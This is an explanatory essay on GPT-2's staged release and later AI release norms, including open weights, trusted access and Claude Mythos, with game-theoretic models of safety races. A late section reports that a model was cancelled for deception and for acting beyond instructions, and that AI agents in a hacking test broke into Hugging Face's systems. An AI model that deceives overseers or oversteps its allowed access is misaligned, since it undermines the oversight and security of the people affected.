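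Leahy kept his model private, but the decision had little direct effect on security. In an *Addendum* he reported that his copy performed significantly worse than OpenAI's original, and it proved weaker than even the smallest version of GPT-2. He called his decision mostly symbolic and wanted it to signal that cooperation should be the default, because somebody would eventually succeed.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, drew the opposite conclusion. They published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 within days of OpenAI's August release, though neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the same as Howard's estimate, although Google provided the computing for free. They argued that if they could do it, many others could too, so withholding the model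 achieved little. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting synthetic text, so publishing one would help defenders.

Gokaslan and colleagues' experience also supported the complaint about reproducibility. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its training data, so they could not tell whether they had filtered theirs the same way. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers, without success. Their copy still did about as well as the original on most of the standard tests they ran. The missing details made an exact comparison harder but did not prevent others from building a working model.

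The Brown students had adapted their code from Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had announced in May. The Grover team had also been cautious, publishing the smaller versions but at first withholding the largest, which was about the size of GPT-2. The team found that Grover detected its own writing with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. This supported the students' argument that defenders needed such models. But the public code also shows how one group's partial release can help a second group replicate a model that a third has withheld.

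Salesforce, a business software company, took different precautions with CTRL, a model that gives users more control over the style and subject of the text. It consulted outside experts before the release, including at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, and published an analysis of the model's possible effects on society. But it released the whole model at once in September, two months before OpenAI finished its staged release, even though CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters.

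The delay therefore meant that for about six months, from February to August 2019, no model like the full GPT-2 was freely available. That is a short time, but OpenAI had not promised more. Those months had some value if people used them to prepare, and OpenAI and its partners did produce useful measurements. The main drawback was that, for part of a year, other researchers had to work with the smaller models or pay to train their own.

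### Judging the decision later

GPT-2 does not seem to have done serious harm after its full release, so the caution looks unnecessary in hindsight, but OpenAI did not know that in February. Delaying a harmless model would have lost researchers some time, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous model once it had published everything. Even a fairly small chance of serious harm can therefore justify a short delay, though not withholding the model indefinitely.

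Clark, who had since left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay, *GPT2, Five Years On*. He thought that people who understand a technology can often foresee what will happen, but have a poor record of predicting its timing, scale and severity. He warned that this is a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He was also wary of giving governments powers that they might never give back, but he stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that they monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. In an online discussion of the essay, he argued that it was worth having more people track what AI systems can do, whatever one expects about the pace of progress.

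### The 2025 dispute

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation for the GPT-2 decision. OpenAI said it used to think of artificial general intelligence as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, all it could do was practise for that moment, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Its approach was now to release systems one after another and learn from how people use them, which it called iterative deployment.

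Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, accused the company of rewriting history. He had helped plan the GPT-2 release, and said it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Nolan reported that Brundage denied any of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he accepted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate at the time.

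OpenAI seems to have softened its wording soon after publication. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version that described the caution as "disproportionate" and said OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The second change corrects an error, since OpenAI released every version of GPT-2 within nine months.

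The documents from 2019 give little support to OpenAI's account of its motives. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It did not mention AGI, let alone its sudden arrival. It said that safety concerns about publishing might "grow over time", which sounds more like gradual progress. Some of OpenAI's staff may have privately expected a sudden leap, but they could have wanted a few months to study a new text generator without expecting one.

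OpenAI's better argument is that GPT-2 was practice. In February it hoped the decision would serve as a case study for the field. By November the direct risk no longer gave it much reason to wait, and it completed the staged release to help "developers of future powerful models". But practising on a weak model is sensible whether progress is sudden or gradual.

Brundage's account fits the period from May onwards very well. At each step, OpenAI looked at how people had used the smaller models, published what it had learned and then decided whether to release the next size. The account fits February less well. OpenAI may already have been discussing a staged approach internally, but it said publicly that it was "not releasing the trained model" and promised a discussion in six months rather than a series of releases.

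"100% consistent" is also too strong because OpenAI now deploys its leading models through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw a model. It could do none of this with the published versions of GPT-2, and could only refuse to publish the next size. Mowshowitz was therefore mistaken when he defended the 2019 decision by saying that iterative deployment had let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while it could still turn the model off.

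Brundage was more worried about the future than about the historical record. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raised concerns would seem alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Such evidence can be hard to get. In the GPT-2 research, months of monitoring produced almost no information about the most capable attackers.

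Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a different problem with OpenAI's new approach. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. The GPT-2 release came close to this, since each version was only two to three times the size of the one before. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than the full GPT-2, so experience with GPT-2 was a much poorer guide to it.

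## Did staged release become normal practice?

Publishing a model in several sizes, smallest first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, never became common, but two other kinds of staged release did. Leading AI companies now mostly sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private, and in 2026 they began giving vetted users the most dangerous abilities first. OpenAI linked its GPT-3 service to GPT-2, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned GPT-2 when announcing their main restrictions of 2026.

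"Staged release" can refer to any of these:

- Staging by size: the developer publishes a weak version, studies what happens, and then publishes stronger ones.
- Staging by form of access: the developer runs the model on its own computers and lets people use it there. It may publish the weights later, or never.
- Staging by users: a small group of vetted people or organisations gets the model before everybody else.

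OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, mainly by size, though it also gave four research partners early access. Gradual release by size "didn't catch on", according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Companies instead tested their models and added safeguards before releasing them. A company that runs its own model has less need to start with a weak version, because it can restrict or withdraw a strong one at any time.

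### GPT-3 as a service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to the model and receive its response. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. It started with a private trial and a waiting list, reviewed what customers wanted to build, and limited how much text they could generate.

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a commercial service, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and a service made it easier to respond to misuse. It also cited GPT-2, explaining that a developer can hardly prevent misuse of a published model but can choose which customers and uses to approve on its own service. This explanation is a documented link between the two releases, but it was also convenient for OpenAI,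 which had set up a profit-making arm the year before and would have had good reason to sell access to GPT-3 even if nobody had worried about GPT-2.

This was much the same as the central access licensing in the *Malicious Use* report. Two of its authors, Clark and Brundage, were at OpenAI when the service opened.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage, Krueger et al., 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies, which it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

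As a precaution, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. After a trial with longer texts, it found that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke its rules. It began to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. The Cornell experiments on GPT-2 had tested whole news articles, so they may have measured the less important risk.

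These discoveries are a good argument for the service as a safety measure, because months of watching online forums had taught OpenAI very little about misuse of GPT-2. But outsiders could not check them, because OpenAI gave no breakdown of the cases and was only "exploring opportunities" to share statistics. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. It had also filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. By March 2022 it was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list.

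### Norms for everyone else

The GPT-2 team had also hoped that the whole field would agree on what to publish and when. The Partnership on AI, which Salesforce had consulted about CTRL, took up the question after the GPT-2 announcement, and OpenAI joined the early discussions. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to describe the possible consequences of their work, research leaders to review those consequences early and praise staff who spotted problems, and conferences to consider them in peer review. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already asked authors for a statement on broader impacts in 2020, but neither that request nor the Partnership's recommendations specified when researchers should withhold a model.

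In 2023 there was still no agreement. Solaiman wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that no standards body existed for release decisions. She cited a survey in which only about half of language-technology researchers thought developers were ethically responsible for the misuse of a system they had published.

Structured access was the idea that lasted. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, used the term in 2022 for letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. He argued that the developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. The GPT-3 service was an obvious example. Companies were already doing this for several reasons, and Shevlane's work gave them a principled description of it. His work is therefore better evidence that the practice had spread than that anyone adopted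 it because of him.

Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and then moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. She took the question with her, and arranged the options on a scale of six levels:

| Level | Example, as first released | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing, or results the developer has selected |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | More access over time |
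| Hosted | Midjourney | A website or app where they can try the model |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights, but not every other component |
| Fully open | BLOOM | The weights, training data, code and documentation |

The staged level fits awkwardly on the scale because it describes a sequence, while the other levels describe forms of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages but ended up as a downloadable model. Still, the scale makes it easy to see that as a system becomes more open, it becomes easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for the developer to control.

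Solaiman also plotted language models from 2018 to 2022 by how they were first released. Closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were mostly released more openly, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind kept the most systems fully closed, and OpenAI restricted access without fully closing it more often than any other company. The timing fits the idea that GPT-2 made withholding models respectable, but language models also became expensive to build and valuable to sell in the same years, and the chart cannot separate the two explanations.

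### When the weights escape

Staging a release by form of access works only while the weights stay private. In August 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reported that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. She thought that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years, so 12 days left little time for it.

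Meta tried staging release by type of user. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later somebody posted them on the online forum 4chan, so anyone could download them. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone, including businesses.

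Both companies had meant to share the weights with some outsiders, but lost control of the schedule. OpenAI had taken the same risk when it shared GPT-2 under agreements with partners, though with only four organisations. Solaiman considered restrictions on downloadable models unreliable, because the developer cannot see whether users pass the files on, but thought they had some use because they make sharing harder. With a model that could do serious damage, though, a single leak is enough to put people at risk. Giving access to more users in stages is much safer if they never receive the weights, which is how companies did it in 2026.

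### The argument over open weights

Some people dispute that leading models should be available only through a hosted service. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and government agencies with data too sensitive to send elsewhere can run them on their own machines. Academic researchers often need the weights for their experiments. The administration also hoped that American open models would become a world standard, a concern that had grown since the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model that January. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release.

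Open weights also reduce the concentration of power that worried some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop. When weights are closed, the few companies that control the best models decide who may use them, for what, and at what price.

The argument against publishing a model's weights is that it gives up every control OpenAI had used on GPT-3 and lets users remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Meta, the best-known American advocate of open models, became less certain about them too. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

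A week later, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published both sizes, of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, on the same day. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests.

For GPT-2, OpenAI had published a small model and looked for misuse before publishing the next. With gpt-oss, it tested for potential misuse before release. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They found that it still fell below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires strong safeguards. This followed a principle OpenAI had stated in March 2025, that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify it. This is a better test than waiting for reports that a smaller version has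 been misused, particularly for skilled attackers, whom OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 could hardly have detected. But it depends on the company's researchers being at least as good at making the model dangerous as the attackers will be.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, although it could still use the information if a user included it in a request. This approach seems less promising for preventing hacking, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

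The protection closed weights provide also depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equivalent model. The Brown University students spent about $50,000 on computing to replicate GPT-2 in 2019. Five years later, training a model of that class cost about $20 (Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Publishing a model adds little risk if comparable open models already exist. Withholding one that is well ahead of them gives others some time, which helps only if they can use it.

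### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

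The evidence of danger was far stronger than for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

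Anthropic released its findings in stages, as it did the model. It described flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. The code doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April.

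By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). CMS mentioned fears that open-weight models could reach similar abilities within six months. OpenAI's caution had delayed the free availability of a model like the full GPT-2 by about the same length of time. Such a delay was worth much more in 2026, because software makers could use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, whereas in 2019 OpenAI and its partners could use it only to take measurements.

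Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview, but it wanted to offer models of that class to everyone eventually. It planned to test new safeguards first on a Claude Opus model that posed less risk. This is the closest current practice to GPT-2's staging by size, because the developer learns from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. OpenAI, however, had used staging to find out whether it needed any safeguards.

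On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. According to mythos.one, an independent website about the models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 drops those safeguards in some fields. Critics quoted in Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* objected that such filters only delay the problem, and that the AI Security Institute had made progress in getting around them during initial testing.

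### Trusted access

OpenAI had already begun staging access by user in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer fixing a product or from somebody planning to attack it. A filter based only on the request must either block the programmer or help the attacker, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Users who verified their identity could do more security work, and teams that needed even fewer restrictions could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also expected that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would soon be available, and wanted defenders to have its best tools before then.

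In April OpenAI added more tiers. Users who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) pointed out that this policy was more generous than Anthropic's, since OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to defenders.

OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6 Astra, delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its report *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. The rating means that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared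 with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account monitoring around the model are meant to catch the rest.

OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers and developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. So the public and the vetted users got the same model with different restrictions.

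In October Anthropic opened its own three-tier scheme for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. Google also restricts its most capable security tools to vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a market analysis, said the three companies had reached this policy independently, although each could see what the others were doing.

Trusted access is now close to normal practice for hacking abilities at these companies. Its drawback, which Solaiman described in 2023, is that the developer decides who counts as trustworthy. The first Glasswing partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, which got early access to a model that smaller competitors could not use. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run the work.

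### A cancelled model and unpublished attacks

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra instead of staging its release, and confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI went straight to GPT-6.2 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), its account of that model's safety tests, on 17 November.

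The worry about GPT-2 was that people would misuse it, and vetting users is a sensible response to that. Vetting does little about a model that deceives the people it works for. Keeping such a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either, because staff may use it there. OpenAI had learned this during the summer, when AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security, and held back certain larger runs for longer. The 2019 debate about publication had not covered pausing or delaying training.

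The latest case is much closer to publication norms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They consulted the US government about what to disclose, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

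Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to have decided how much to publish by considering what others could do with the result, which is what the *Malicious Use* report meant by pre-publication risk assessment. But cryptographers and security researchers had been making such judgements long before 2018, and the report had borrowed from them.

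### Was GPT-2 the precedent?

Journalists and critics compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2 as soon as Anthropic announced it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not make the comparison. Anthropic justified Glasswing by the flaws its model had found and the time defenders needed. OpenAI based its decisions about Astra on its own safety policy. In December both companies appealed to best practice in cryptography. OpenAI did discuss GPT-2 in 2025, when it presented the decision as an approach it had left behind, although it also said it might limit future models to trusted users.

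The clearest connection is that Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped make the GPT-2 decision, later co-founded Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, treats this as evidence of a publicity routine. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complained that Anthropic had declared a model too dangerous, then added some guardrails and sold it, having "played the media like a fiddle". The programmer Simon Willison disagreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The Decoder reported that he accepted that such warnings are a great way to create excitement about a model, but expected this one to be justified. The thousands of flaws support Willison's view. Anthropic's quick public release is less damning than Marcus suggests, since the company had said in April that it wanted to offer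 similar models widely once it had safeguards.

Commercial motives explain much of this practice. Companies would probably have moved to services without any concern about misuse, because a service brings in money and keeps competitors from copying the weights. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how both companies, while preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, had to convince investors that they were growing and assure governments that their models were safe. A scandal would have been expensive for either company at that point. Starting with few customers also helps a company that is short of chips.

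Security concerns explain better than these motives the decisions to turn away paying customers for nine weeks and to cancel a model a month before its launch. Before GPT-2, people who found a flaw in software already commonly told its maker privately and waited before publishing, so that users could install a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, had been giving companies 90 days since 2014. Glasswing applied the same custom to a model that finds thousands of flaws, and Anthropic could have designed it that way even if OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 on the first day.

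In 2019, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 was very useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent for future projects, The Decoder recalled. OpenAI's own explanation of how it released the GPT-3 service supports her prediction. The evidence linking the staged release to the restrictions of 2026 is weaker, consisting of a few shared staff and a resemblance between the two.

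## Why did OpenAI's researchers expect competition to weaken safety?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that an AI company that takes time over safety risks losing its place to a rival that doesn't. Even if every company would prefer to be careful, each might cut back on safety for fear that the others will. Later mathematical models mostly support this, but only for some levels of risk. An older model and a newer one give different results on whether it is safer for companies to see each other's progress. Because the argument also depends on what companies expect of one another, talk of a race could help start one.

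### Weaker reasons to be careful

Askell and her co-authors called development responsible if most people would find the remaining risks tolerable and the evidence about them good enough. A responsible company tests its systems, studies their likely social effects, and is willing to delay or abandon a release. The paper mostly assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and her co-authors didn't believe this but wanted to examine a bad case, since other motives, such as employees' consciences, usually favour caution.

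Even a company that cares only about profit normally has reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts can make the company pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. OpenAI's researchers thought all three incentives worked less well in AI.

Customers cannot inspect a neural network, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to find out which are safe when the first failure might be catastrophic. The developers may not know how dangerous a system is either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety without meaning to.

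Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to one company that can afford to pay. AI often harms people who never bought it, such as defendants whom a biased program wrongly rates as dangerous. A court can't easily blame one company for a general loss of trust in what people read online, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

Few laws were aimed at AI in 2019. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies could escape those rules by moving to another country. The researchers also considered a more speculative possibility, that a sudden leap in AI could put one company years ahead of everybody else. That company might gain so much power that it no longer had to worry about customers or courts.

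### The cost of coming second

Safety work takes money and time, and sometimes makes the product less attractive, as when a developer limits the speed of a self-driving car. Delay hurts a company most when being first to market is an advantage. The first company can take out patents, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure researchers and chips before they become scarce.

If one company cuts its testing to release a product sooner, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, so they cut their testing too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. OpenAI's researchers thought this race to the bottom could continue until winning was barely worth it.

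In a talk at Harvard that April, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), Askell asked why competition doesn't lead other industries to cut corners in the same way. Drug companies, for example, also gain from reaching the market early. The paper's answer is that regulators, lawsuits and lost customers make an unsafe drug so expensive for its maker that competition cannot push safety below an acceptable level. It calls this the most plausible explanation but accepts that there could be others, such as that trying to build a big lead might be a bad strategy in most technological races.

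Collective action problems between companies can benefit the public. In a price war, the companies would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers get lower prices. A race to the bottom on safety is more like pollution, because it also harms people outside the industry.

### A game for two companies

To find out what would help, the authors used a simple game. A company "cooperates" if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and "defects" if it doesn't. Cooperating companies can still compete on everything else. Each company's result depends on what its rival does:

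| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is what it can expect from being careful, and the right side is what it can expect from cutting corners. The companies have a collective action problem if both would prefer a to d but neither finds it rational to cooperate. The authors drew five factors from this condition, and OpenAI illustrated them in its summary of the paper:

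| Factor | Change in the game | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies reveal how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Companies all gain from preventing failures and misuse early |
| Low exposure | b rises | EU law requires lead-free solder, so a maker that ignores the rule cannot take sales there from those that follow it |
| Low advantage | c falls | A USB plug that departs from the standard won't fit most devices |
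| Shared downside | d falls | A nuclear accident like Three Mile Island damages the whole industry |

(A footnote in the paper swaps b and c when it lists these changes. The condition itself and the main text agree with the table.)

As an invented example, let a = 8, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 3. Both companies would rather have 8 each than 3 each. But each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, getting 10 instead of 8 if the rival is careful and 3 instead of 0 if the rival also cuts corners. It therefore never cooperates, however much it trusts its rival.

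Now suppose customers start to avoid a careless company when they can buy from a careful one, which lowers c to 6. The company cooperates if

8p > 6p + 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.6

If some customers also stay loyal to a careful company when its rival cuts corners, b might rise to 2. The company then needs to believe there is only a little over a one in three chance that its rival will cooperate.

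Trust made no difference in this example until c fell below a. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and one that cuts corners today may lose the others' cooperation later. That risk lowers c without any change in the law or the market, so the authors thought a game played only once would make people too pessimistic. They also noted that very fast progress in AI would leave fewer later rounds for retaliation.

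### Close rivals and too much information

The paper built on a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

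A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in capability by an amount Δ. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ, which would give it at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when

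s = Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.3 and the enmity is halved, the chance falls to 40%. Askell and colleagues likewise concluded that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together.

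More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With the highest enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks if they are weak, while a leader that knows every team's capability takes more risks if a rival is close. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then less likely to win in a larger field.

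### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues proposed four ways to make cooperation more likely:

- **Promote accurate beliefs.** Companies should explain the risks of careless development, correct the idea that their interests conflict more than they do, and make it widely known that others share their concerns.
- **Work together on research.** They could share safety datasets and benchmarks, study how to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended, or develop defences against fake media, as long as they obeyed competition law.
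- **Open up to oversight.** They could explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit their laboratories, or pay people to find flaws. The authors did not want full transparency, and preferred companies to open up gradually so that nobody risked much at any one step.
- **Reward high standards.** Praise, money and legal penalties could all help, as could early access to the newest computing hardware for companies that behaved well.

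The paper called these strategies "robustly desirable", meaning that each should improve at least one factor and probably not harm the others much. It left the details to later work, including Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets. It cited OpenAI's assist clause as an example of a company's attempt to avoid a race.

The first three strategies are most useful when companies have misjudged the risks or each other. If cutting corners really is more profitable, somebody has to change the rewards. In the original example, a fine of 4 for every company that cut corners would lower c from 10 to 6 and d from 3 to −1, so being careful would be more profitable whatever the rival did.

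The paper's examples also suggest that voluntary cooperation needs government backing. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. People generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The authors suggested the reason may be the institute's agreement with a government regulator that can punish companies.

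### How well the argument holds up

The authors acknowledged that coming second is sometimes better, because a later company can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If being first brings little advantage in AI, companies have less reason to race, so the authors described the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. They also admitted that real companies choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to cooperate, and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

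The game shows what would follow from given payoffs but cannot show what the payoffs are. Models with more detail suggest that the problem arises only in certain conditions. In the same month, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whichever strategies do well. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. When they are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large and close, the results depend on the probability of that setback:

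- Above 78%, self-interest is enough to make developers careful.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but competition makes them unsafe.
- Below 33%, they do better on average by being unsafe, and safety rules would hold them back.

Han and colleagues concluded that regulation that ignored these differences could do harm. But they measured welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the bystanders Askell and colleagues worried about. The model therefore cannot show that the public should accept a one-in-three chance of disaster.

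Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the danger is low, but self-interest makes them slow down to match the progress of safety when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too. That small loss is enough to keep it racing, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

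Fudenberg and Koh also found that hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in their older model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond even if they know a rival is cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point, because AI companies release new systems repeatedly and can react to one another. Their model also supports the proposal to open up AI development.

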